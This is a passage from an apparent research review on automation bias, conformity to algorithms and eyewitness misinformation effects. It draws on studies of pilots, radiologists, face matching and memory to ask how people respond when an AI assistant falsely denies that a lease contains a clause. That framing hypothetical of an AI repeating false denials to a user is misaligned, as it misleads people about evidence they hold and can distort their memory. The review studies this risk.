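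The benefit of training did not carry over to professionals when Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell tested airline crews in an aircraft simulator. Their 2001 study found no effect of either the training about errors or the prompt to verify. A warning that an AI can make mistakes tells people less than the training did, so there is little reason to expect it to help much.

The results on accountability were similarly divided. Mosier and colleagues describe a study in which students held responsible for their accuracy or overall performance checked more often and made fewer errors of both kinds than other students. They also responded just as quickly.

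The researchers in the 1998 experiment with pilots created the same contrast by telling some pilots that their performance would be monitored and that they would have to justify it in an interview. They told the others that the data-collection computer had broken down, switched off the monitors and pointed the video camera away. This made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation did double-check more and make fewer omission errors, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments whatever an experimenter tells them.

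Letting people experience an automation failure during training looks more promising than warning them about it. In research by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, cited in the 2012 report, people whose training included a failure became less complacent than people who had only heard that the automation was imperfect.

The kind of information an aid displays can also matter. The same report describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on in-flight icing, in which one display showed pilots the state of the ice and another gave commands for handling it. Both displays improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the command display did more harm than the status display. The report suggests supporting people's assessment of a situation before recommending an action, an idea that newer display designs have developed further.

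### Later findings outside the cockpit

The basic result has appeared in some settings but not in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the positive findings came from paid online workers judging things in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that these participants may have had little incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

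Lack of incentive can't be the full explanation, given what the airline pilots did. Trained clinicians have also accepted software's wrong readings of evidence they could interpret themselves. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

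*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions reduced everyone's accuracy, but least among the most experienced. Mosier's pilots showed the opposite pattern with experience. One possible reason is that a radiologist's experience consists largely of reading the evidence itself, whereas a pilot's includes thousands of hours in which the warning system was right. With so few studies, the difference could also be chance.

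Research is mixed on whether time pressure makes things worse by leaving less opportunity to check, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI. The study suggests that the effect depends on the task.

The size of the effect also depends on what researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in a 2012 review, which counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then changed to the system's wrong answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* likewise counted only people who switched their answer to match the advice. Its rates were all below 10%, compared with 65% in Skitka's simulator, but Skitka's students were busy steering and did not record an answer before the message appeared. Committing to a judgment first may make people harder to mislead, or requiring that judgment may exclude those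 who would not have looked at the evidence unless asked.

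## Image experiments with wrong answers about pictures in full view

The students in Skitka's simulator were steering while the gauges changed, so many of those who followed a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges. That is less likely in most experiments with pictures, because participants usually see the picture and a wrong verdict about it on the same screen and only have to decide which to go by. These experiments come closest to a false denial, although the verdict is normally a label, such as "different people", rather than a sentence about what the picture shows.

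### From a roomful of people to an algorithm

Many of these experiments are modelled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's work with groups of people in the early 1950s. Asch asked each participant which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the rest of the group were working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which tests AI models for similar behaviour, gives the rate of conformity in Asch's 1951 experiment as 32%. In later work, people conformed more when the lines were closer in length.

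That later result fits what the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called *informational influence* in 1955, in which people give more weight to others' answers as evidence when they are less certain. But someone can also be sure that the group is wrong and go along with it because dissent is unpleasant, which psychologists call *normative influence*. Neither failure to check nor discounting covers this case, because the person has looked at the lines and believes what they saw.

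Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, replaced the group with an algorithm. In four studies, 1,445 crowd-workers, who do short paid tasks online, classified simple images with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. People could do the task perfectly without help, but a substantial share of participants followed the wrong recommendations. In an earlier report of three studies with 1,085 workers, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, Liel and Zalmanson (2023) found that workers followed wrong recommendations on 8.8% to 26.5% of tasks.

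If people working alone make no mistakes on such images, the advice must have caused nearly all of these errors, which makes the rates easier to interpret than those from harder tasks. The highest rate is not far below Asch's, although a worker at a computer can reject a label without facing anyone. An average rate can't show whether most workers occasionally accepted wrong labels or a few accepted them almost every time.

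Another experiment points to the second pattern. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed 169 psychology students squares made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. The students pretended these were tissue samples and diagnosed a disease from whichever colour was in the majority. Half of them also saw a diagnosis from a fictitious AI above each sample. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples but wrong about all ten with one particular 40/60 mix of colours. On those ten, students with the AI made 2.21 errors on average, and students without it made 0.69. The AI therefore added about 15 percentage points to the error rate, which is within Liel and Zalmanson's range.

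Students with the AI made an average of 2.21 errors, with a standard deviation of 3.17, so many made few or none while a minority followed the AI much of the time. Students who made more of these errors also thought the AI was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. Trust may have led them to follow the AI, or they may have rated it highly because they didn't notice its mistakes.

On some tasks, people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from a machine. In *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) reported early results in which misleading AI recommendations persuaded workers more than recommendations presented as coming from a crowd. In their 2023 report, people again conformed more to algorithms than to identical human advice. Advice from "the crowd" was only text on a screen, with nobody in the room to contradict, so this doesn't mean that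 a machine exerts more social pressure than Asch's group did.

Whether people follow an AI over a human may also depend on the question. PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (2023) describes two experiments that showed participants one answer from an AI and one supposedly from a human. Participants conformed more to the AI when estimating the number of dots in an image, but more to the supposed human when judging which of two concepts better suited a picture from the card game Dixit. Checking whether a clause appears in a lease is more like counting dots than interpreting a picture, so when an AI falsely denies that the clause is there, it is probably answering the kind of question on which people listen to machines most.

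### Faces that are hard to tell apart

When people judge whether two photographs show the same stranger, they get 20% to 30% of standard test pairs wrong, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Because the task is so difficult, following an accurate system is often reasonable. Mistakes can still be serious, since border staff rely on such systems to catch impostors and police have wrongly arrested people after face-recognition matches.

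Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their experiments on automatic passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed different people. A label next to each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong, and the rest were "unresolved". All the students learned that some labels were wrong. In the first experiment they had to ignore the labels, and in the second they had to check each pair carefully before answering.

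| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | the same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | the same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The unresolved pairs are the best baseline, because they gave the students no verdict. Compared with these, wrong labels lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points among students who were ignoring the labels, too little to distinguish from chance. Among students who were checking the labels, accuracy fell by 8 points on pairs showing the same person and 21 on pairs showing different people. An instruction to check a verdict may make people think about it more, but the difference between the two groups' accuracy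 on wrongly labelled pairs did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

The students did not simply copy the labels. Those who were checking gave the wrong answer to 15% of correctly labelled same-person pairs and 30% of correctly labelled different-person pairs. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that seeing wrong labels early on had made the students wary, so in the third experiment they built up trust first. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and for the first 70 the students were also told after each answer whether it was right. In the final 70 pairs, where wrong labels appeared, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones for same-person pairs, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs.

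The 39-point drop is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in the final 70. The students also became worse at spotting different people when a pair came without a verdict, getting as few as 40% of these unresolved pairs right. They may have come to expect matches, because the feedback had shown them that nearly every pair was the same person. Staff at a passport gate are in the same position because impostors are rare there.

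Labels may have produced these results by drawing attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer or the other. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit. One group saw no labels. The others saw a "same" or "different" label with each pair and read that either a person or a computer had made the decision. Each pair carried a "same" label for half of these volunteers and a "different" label for the other half.

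When the label was "same", volunteers judged 72% of same-person pairs and 25% of different-person pairs to show the same person. When it was "different", the figures were 66% and 17%, and without labels they were 70% and 19%. The volunteers' ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart hardly changed. Howard and colleagues conclude that the volunteers paid just as much attention to the faces, but required less resemblance to answer "same" when that was already the label. That would be closer to discounting than to failing to check.

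But occasional copying would have produced almost the same numbers. If volunteers had copied the label without looking on 8% of pairs, and had judged the rest as well as the group without labels, they would have answered "same" for 72% and 25% of pairs when told "same", and for 64% and 17% when told "different". The results therefore rule out widespread inattention, but volunteers may still have copied the label on about one pair in twelve.

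Labels shifted these volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether they came from a person or a computer. Yet when Howard and colleagues asked beforehand, 18% said they did not trust other people to identify someone, and only 8% said this about computers. So the preference for algorithms among Liel and Zalmanson's crowd-workers does not always hold. Perhaps people see recognising faces as less of a job for computers than counting.

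Time pressure makes people rely more on a face-recognition system, but it is less clear that it makes them more likely to accept the system's errors. In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave a first answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and answered again. The faces had disappeared by then, so participants compared the verdict with a fresh memory. Overall, the system's help raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain after two-second views.

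On pairs that the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after two-second views, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants changed their answers more often after shorter views, on 17.7% of pairs at two seconds and 14.8% at ten, mainly because more of their first answers were wrong.

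Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more than viewing time. On pairs where the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time if they had been guessing, 15% if they had answered "probably" and 7% if they had answered "definitely". These percentages include pairs on which the participant had already made the same mistake as the system, so participants switched more often than this when they disagreed with it.

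If a person is right 65% of the time, a system is right 92.3% of the time, and their errors are independent, the person has only about a 13% chance of being right when the two disagree. These participants would therefore have done best to accept the system's answer every time. The published counts imply that they switched to its answer only about half the time when it was right and they were wrong, and about four times in ten when they were right and it was wrong. They overrelied and underrelied on it in the same session because they could hardly tell which contradictions to accept.

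Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people underrelied on a face-recognition system even though it made no mistakes. They told 110 Londoners that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, then showed them 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them showing different people. Participants judged each pair alone and then again with the system's output. They could have scored 100% by copying the system, but none of them reached that score.

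Half of the participants saw only the system's verdict, "match" or "mismatch", while the others saw a similarity score. Both formats helped people equally in telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. But participants who saw only verdicts became more inclined to answer "match", even when they judged a new pair before its verdict appeared. Nine in ten verdicts were "match", so earlier verdicts had apparently changed how they approached the next pair. Participants who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was near the borderline, while those who saw only verdicts changed theirs by similar amounts however close the case was.

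Mueller and colleagues also gave a questionnaire about trust in AI to the participants who saw only the system's verdicts. Their scores had almost no correlation with how much they benefited from its advice (−0.04). How well they did alone was a better predictor (0.37), and weaker participants tended to benefit less.

### Mammograms and trained readers

Untrained people may defer to a system's judgment about faces because they have little skill of their own to rely on. Radiologists, by contrast, have practised for years on the kind of image they are asked to judge. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate images on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings, while seeing the category suggested by a supposed AI. The suggestion was right in all ten training cases and wrong in 12 of the 40 cases that followed.

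| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, and experience helped only when it was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI reads correctly would therefore not learn who could catch the AI's mistakes. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly.

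The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the AI. The radiologists did not read the mammograms without it (a limitation also reported in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging), and the 12 cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others. The "AI" was also a simulation that was wrong 30% of the time. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so radiologists might defer even more to a system that was seldom wrong.

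A later experiment did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps of the image regions that had influenced the AI. The ratings came from a real AI model, but the researchers secretly shifted 30% of them by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

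The radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when the AI's rating came first. When it came second, they revised their reading towards the altered rating in 33.9% of cases, so committing to a judgment first gave them almost no extra protection. AuntMinnieEurope reports that both rates roughly halved with heatmaps, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the heatmaps came in the final round, when the radiologists had already seen every case twice, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. The study also had only six readers, too few to say much about radiologists in general.

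The experimenters planted the errors in both studies, but *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used the real mistakes of a commercial system that marks suspicious regions on mammograms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again with the system six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the system.

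These were omission errors, because the AI left regions unmarked without explicitly denying that they contained cancer. Readers' fixation rate was only slightly lower for the missed cancers, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without the AI. Most of the 32-point drop therefore probably didn't come from readers barely examining the images, although an average fixation rate doesn't show whether anyone looked at the tumour. The results would fit "looking but not seeing", the explanation Manzey and his co-authors proposed for their life-support simulation.

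When the system raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they had worked alone. Deference to the system can still explain this if a weak warning reassures people. Each mark carried a suspicion score out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which no mark scored above 35. Six of the ten readers had flagged something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Alternatively, readers may have become less inclined to suspect cancer in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better handling of false alarms. The study had no second unaided round to test this.

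Errors are much less common in ordinary screening, where AI has improved results overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with no increase in false positives. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The AI made them more accurate and, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Radiologists could defer strongly to AI and still achieve these average results, but their deference would harm the few women whose cancers the system misses and an unaided reader would have found.

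### Belief, discomfort and stakes

People who accept a wrong verdict about a face or mammogram may sincerely believe it, because the image leaves room for doubt. Liel and Zalmanson used simple images that leave very little room for doubt. They propose that normative pressure contributes to conformity even when nobody else is present, because algorithms have a kind of official standing in workplaces. Discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically explained part of their participants' conformity. But people may feel this discomfort because they fear they are wrong, so the measure can't fully separate pressure from doubt.

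Crowd-workers also have a practical reason to agree with the AI. On many platforms, the person who posts a task can refuse to pay for answers that seem wrong. If workers suspect that this person will check their answers against the AI's, it is prudent to repeat even an obvious error, so doing so is not evidence that they believe it.

The workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large impact on real life. This suggests that they conformed for some reason other than sincere belief, because someone who thought the AI could see better would have no reason to follow it less when more depended on the answer. Higher stakes might, however, stop someone who was going along to avoid trouble, or make someone who had barely glanced at the image look properly, and the result is consistent with either explanation.

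The radiologists were reading test cases, so they might accept fewer wrong AI answers in a clinic, where their decisions would affect patients. That is uncertain, because the clinicians who accepted a quarter of the wrong electrocardiogram labels were treating real patients.

Wanting to please an employer can also make people follow an AI less. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies workers' concern about how they look to others as a reason for not using AI, because someone who accepts every recommendation may seem lazy or dispensable. Participants classified 50 images, saw the AI's recommendation after each choice, and could switch if it differed. The AI misclassified some images that were easy for people, while others were so hard for people that blindly following the AI was the best strategy. A worker who wanted to look independent would avoid errors on the easy images but make more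 on the hard ones. Wanting to make a good impression can therefore increase or reduce conformity, depending on what the worker thinks the employer wants to see.

The same ambiguity appeared in an experiment with numbers instead of images. The Psychonomic Society's *People conform* describes a study by Weger and colleagues in which people chose the better of two job candidates, defined as the one with the higher combined score. Two computer algorithms recommended the wrong candidate in nearly half of the 30 rounds. Participants frequently followed them, and did so more often if they had just played an immersive video game. The researchers saw this effect of the game as a possible sign that people wanted the computer's approval. But the game might also have raised participants' opinion of computers in general, so they may have followed the advice because they believed it.

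A more direct test is to compare what people say in front of others with what they write privately. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) did this with moral dilemmas. When other people influenced participants, 56% of spoken answers differed dramatically from the same participants' private written answers. The figure was under 1% when an AI gave a recommendation and 2.6% when it also gave its reasoning. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning conformed about as much as those influenced by people, so they seem to have accepted its answer privately too, rather than ignoring it. However, moral dilemmas have no visible right answer, so people can change their minds about them without doubting what they see.

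The best evidence from picture experiments that some people come to believe the AI is that they keep making its errors after it is gone. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 100 participants classified 60 samples with the biased AI and then 25 without it. In the second part, they kept making the AI's errors, although the colours were still in plain view. A wish to avoid disagreeing with the AI can't easily explain this, because there was no longer any recommendation to agree with. Participants may have learned from the AI's labels that samples with that mix of colours counted as diseased, or as healthy, and kept applying that rule without misperceiving any particular sample.

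## Memory experiments on contradictions of what a witness saw

In most of the picture experiments, participants could look again before they answered. People who no longer have the evidence must rely on memory. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how false information affects such memories, mainly to find out how far courts can rely on eyewitnesses. In their standard experiment, participants watch an event, receive false information about it, and then take a test of what they saw. The false information usually comes from a questionnaire or a written account, but in some recent studies it comes from a chatbot.

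### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 colour slides of a red Datsun turning a corner and knocking down a pedestrian. One slide, on screen for about three seconds, showed the car at a stop sign for some students and at a yield sign for the others. The students then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign, such as a stop sign when they had seen a yield sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students picked the slide they had seen before from each of a series of pairs.

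Students whose question had named the right sign picked the correct slide 75% of the time, compared with 41% for those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, so the misled students did worse than chance. The 34-point gap overstates the harm because the other group's question had reminded them of the correct answer. In a later experiment with different slides, the comparison group read nothing about the tested details, and the gap was about 15 points (55% against 71%).

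The questionnaire mentioned the wrong sign only within a question about something else. To find out whether students had noticed it and were just going along with the experimenter, the researchers repeated the procedure with 90 people. They then explained the purpose of the study and asked which sign each person had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had picked the wrong slide, only two answered both parts correctly. Even among the 13 misled students who had picked the right slide, only four did. In total, six of the 30 answered both parts correctly, compared with about five expected from random guessing.

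Most of the misled students therefore seem never to have known of the contradiction, whereas the tenant is told outright that a sentence is not in the lease.

### What the false information changes

The false sign may have overwritten the real one in memory. Alternatively, people may remember both signs but confuse their sources, and so believe the sign from the questionnaire was in the slides. The pilots who remembered nonexistent fire indications may have made this kind of mistake. A third possibility is that the false sign did not affect the original memory, and people who had forgotten the real sign, or never noticed it, reported the one they had read about.

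Many students probably had no memory of the sign that could be damaged. When Loftus and colleagues asked 90 people to fill in a diagram of the accident right after they saw the slides, 45% drew or named the correct sign. The figure rose to over half when the diagram included a car near the intersection to draw attention to that spot.

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual test could not show any damage to memory, and they designed one that could. Tversky and Tuchin (1989) describe the experiments in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*. Participants saw slides of an office theft that showed, for example, a Coke can on a desk. Misled participants later read an account that mentioned a 7-Up can. The usual test offers a choice between Coke and 7-Up. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead offered Coke and a brand that appeared in neither the slides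 nor the account, such as Sunkist.

For example, suppose that 40 out of 100 people remember the Coke can, whatever they read later, and that 30 of the other 60 in the misled group remember reading about a 7-Up can. People guess if they remember neither of the brands they are offered.

| Correct answers out of 100, with no damage to memory | Coke or 7-Up? | Coke or Sunkist? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a neutral account | 70 | 70 |
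| Read about a 7-Up can | 55 | 70 |

On the usual test, the misled group scores 15 points lower even though the account has not erased anyone's memory. The 30 people who remember the 7-Up choose it, whereas without the account they would have guessed and half would have been right. On the modified test, which offers Sunkist instead of 7-Up, they have to guess like everyone else who has forgotten the Coke. If the account had erased the Coke from the memories of 20 people, the misled group's score on this test would fall to 60. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no difference between the groups on the modified test, although the misled group still scored lower on the usual one.

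Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The fate of memory*, called this explanation plausible but replied that the modified test might not be sensitive enough to detect a small effect. Tversky and Tuchin pointed out a more specific weakness, which is that people who know they never saw a Sunkist can will pass the modified test even if they no longer remember the Coke can.

They therefore asked about each brand separately. Seventy-two students saw the office slides and read an account that misled them about either the drink or a magazine. When the account had not misled them about an item, 65% recognised the original, compared with 43% when it had. Misled students accepted the suggested item 62% of the time. They rejected entirely new brands as often as the others did (76%), so the account had not made them careless in general.

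Nineteen percent of the misled students said they had seen both the original and the suggested item. Their memory of the original had evidently survived, which fits source confusion better than overwriting. Another 43% accepted only the suggested item, and it is harder to tell which explanation applies to them. McCloskey and Zaragoza suggested that some of these students had forgotten the original for reasons unrelated to the suggestion, remembered the suggested 7-Up, and reasoned that there had been only one can. Tversky and Tuchin thought this unlikely to explain many of the answers, because the office was cluttered enough to contain two cans.

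Students' confidence did not help distinguish true memories from false ones. Those who wrongly accepted the suggested item rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for those who correctly rejected it.

The dispute continued in *The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), which repeated one of the 1978 experiments online, using an accident filmed in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than the comparison group. When the researchers offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their confidence, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that part of the effect comes from people answering strategically and the rest from a real change in memory.

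In a further experiment, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading version before the original event. It didn't mislead people, though it should have if people report a false detail simply because it comes to mind more readily. The researchers take this as support for the view that later information overwrites earlier memories or blocks access to them, but they warn that the change of order may have affected the result.

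When a witness can no longer check the evidence, how we should judge the mistake depends on which of these explanations is correct. Repeating what a questionnaire implied is often reasonable for a witness who has forgotten the sign, because no other information is available. If the witness's memory has changed, the witness no longer has anything that would prompt doubt.

### Noticing the conflict

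People can fail to notice that a false detail conflicts with their memory. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) proposed in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* that people resist false details mainly when they detect the conflict, and tested this in four experiments with 570 people.

In one experiment, 180 students saw slides of a man stealing a wallet from a woman's bag. They then read an account of the theft on a computer, one sentence at a time, supposedly to judge a graduate student's writing. One version contained seven false details that the students were later tested on. For instance, it described a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. On questions about those details, students who had read the false version made errors 44% of the time, compared with 29% for those who had read a neutral one. Among students given the false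 version, slower readers were better at resisting the false details.

Slow readers may simply be careful people, so in later experiments the researchers told some participants to read slowly and others to read as fast as they could. Those told to read slowly noticed more discrepancies. In a separate experiment, participants told to read slowly were also more resistant to the false details. This is good evidence that slower reading has both effects. The evidence that people resist false details because they notice discrepancies is less direct, since the researchers measured noticing and resistance in different groups.

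The wording of the false information also affects what people remember. Tousignant and colleagues describe a 1981 study by Loftus about an intruder who had no moustache. People were more likely to remember a moustache after being asked whether the intruder "who was tall and had a moustache" had said anything than after being asked whether the moustache was light or dark brown. The second question draws attention to the moustache, so people are more likely to realise they never saw one.

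Warnings seem to work in a similar way. In a 1982 study by Greene, Flynn and Loftus, people who were warned just before reading that the account might be misleading read it more slowly and remembered the event more accurately than people who got no warning.

These findings are mildly reassuring about false denials. If an assistant says "the lease contains no such sentence", its claim is directly about the disputed detail, and a tenant who remembers the sentence is likely to notice the contradiction. A passing mention of "the usual 12 hours' notice" in a summary of a lease that requires 24 is much closer to what misled people in these experiments.

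A conflict is also hard to notice once the memory has faded. In their largest experiment, with 648 students, Loftus, Miller and Burns varied the delay before the test from zero to one week. Students who had read nothing about the sign were up to 87% correct immediately after the slides but no better than chance after two days. Among misled students, 46% later picked the right slide when the misleading question came straight after the slides, compared with 31.5% when it came just before the delayed test.

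Forgetting explains this about as well as a failure to notice does. After two days, more people have no memory of the sign and will accept any suggestion, as McCloskey and Zaragoza's account predicts. A twenty-minute delay is apparently too short to matter, because it did not affect how readily people accepted the false details in the wallet experiment.

A strong memory doesn't always protect people from false information, either. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes a study of people who can recall events from their own lives in exceptional detail. They accepted false information as often as other people did, though their talent may not extend to slides in a laboratory.

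### Blatant contradictions

If people resist the false details they notice, a glaring error might do more good than harm by making a witness suspicious of everything else from the same source. In the 1979 study *Reactions to blatantly contradictory information*, Loftus reported that participants were not misled by a blatantly false detail, and that those who had read one were also less susceptible to subtler false details than participants who had read only the subtle ones. Researchers often cited the study as evidence that noticing an obvious falsehood works like a warning.

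The second effect would matter a great deal for AI, because an assistant that flatly denied something its user clearly remembered would also make the user more wary of its less obvious mistakes.

O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, tried to reproduce these results in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the results are known. In their first experiment, which copied the original, one group read an account with four subtle false details, and the other read the same four plus a blatant one. The second experiment used a video instead of slides and an account with four misleading and four neutral details. It also varied whether participants took a memory test before reading the account.

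Neither of the 1979 effects replicated, although both experiments had enough participants to detect them. People did not reliably resist the blatant detail, and reading it did not reliably protect them against the others. The researchers also analysed the data in many defensible ways. Most analyses showed no significant benefit from the blatant detail, but a few did, so a small protective effect is still possible.

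In *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, Loftus (2025) responded to the failed replication of her own finding. She writes that the replication suggests even blatant misinformation can influence people and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

The results may differ because experimenters call a false detail "blatant" when they expect people to notice it, and some people don't. Studies that ask participants what they noticed have results closer to the original finding. In *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger had people watch slide shows, read accounts with false details, and report during the test whether anything had changed between the two. False details harmed memory overall. But when people had noticed a change and still remembered it, they recognised the original detail better than they would have without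 the false one. In Washington University's *Misinformation may improve event recall, study finds* (2017), Roediger says that misinformation about a well-remembered event "can actually boomerang". Higham (2017) also found that people remembered an event better when they had detected discrepancies in a later account.

People who remember a detail well are the most likely to notice when someone gets it wrong, so some of the apparent benefit of noticing in these results may come from memories that were better to begin with. Noticing the error may still help, because a person who thinks "no, it was a tavern" has just rehearsed the right answer.

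An AI user who notices a false denial may therefore remember the clause more firmly. But the replication gives no reason to assume that a more outrageous denial will make users notice it, or that noticing one denial will keep them from being misled by the next one.

### What other witnesses say

Witnesses to the same crime often talk to each other before the police interview them, and one person's mistake can end up in another's statement. Psychologists call this *memory conformity*. Hearing a false detail from another witness resembles a disagreement with an AI more closely than reading one in a misleading questionnaire does, because the detail comes from someone who claims to know what happened.

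How much people adopt from a fellow witness's account depends partly on how they compare that witness with themselves. In *Would you believe an intoxicated witness?*, Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2022) review earlier experiments in which the other witness's confidence affected how much people adopted, as did which of the two had better eyesight. People adopted less from a partner they knew to have little credibility. Yet in another study, they repeated as many false details from a completely inaccurate partner as from a mostly accurate one. People were apparently responding to how believable the other witness seemed, and they were poor at judging that witness's accuracy from the statements themselves.

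A cover story can also make a source seem more knowledgeable than the witness. In the 1978 experiment with the 15-point gap, the false account supposedly came from someone who had much more time to view the slides. The researchers did not vary this claim, so the result can't show how much it added to the gap.

Bartlett's own experiment varied a witness's credibility by changing what she had been drinking. The 281 participants watched a video of a scuffle outside a pub. In one version, the female witness had been drinking wine and was slurring her words, and in the other she had drunk only orange juice. Participants then read the statement she gave to the police, which contained zero, two, or four false details, and answered questions about the video.

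Participants rated the drunk witness as less credible than the sober one, at 1.72 compared with 2.09 on a three-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference in how much misinformation participants repeated from the two witnesses, and concluded that doubting a source does not make people better at rejecting its false suggestions. However, participants did repeat slightly less from the drunk witness, as one would expect if they discounted what she said. When the statement contained four false details, they repeated an average of 0.80 from the sober witness and 0.55 from the drunk one. When it contained two, the averages were 0.33 and 0.10. The researchers also calculated that the study had little statistical power to detect an effect that worked through credibility.

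The credibility ratings also show how few errors people noticed. Although participants had just watched the video themselves, they rated a statement with two false details about as credible as an accurate one (2.02 and 2.07). They rated a statement with four false details lower, at 1.64. Participants were also about as confident when they repeated the witness's errors as when they answered correctly, but much less confident in errors they had made up themselves.

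Most research on conformity can't separate the number of people who make a false claim from the number of times a witness hears it. O’Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase …*. In their first experiment, 267 students watched a bank robbery from a television series and then read three interviews. Some students read each false claim once and others read it three times, and the interviews came from either one witness or three.

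Repetition made students more suggestible, but one witness who repeated a claim three times misled them as much as three witnesses who agreed. A second experiment replaced the transcripts with videos to make it obvious that three different people were speaking, and the number of witnesses still made no difference. The researchers think people respond to how easily a claim comes to mind and pay little attention to where they heard it.

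An assistant that repeats its denial whenever the user objects is like the single witness who repeats a claim. The repetitions are weak evidence, but they may still change what the user later remembers.

### Chatbots that question witnesses

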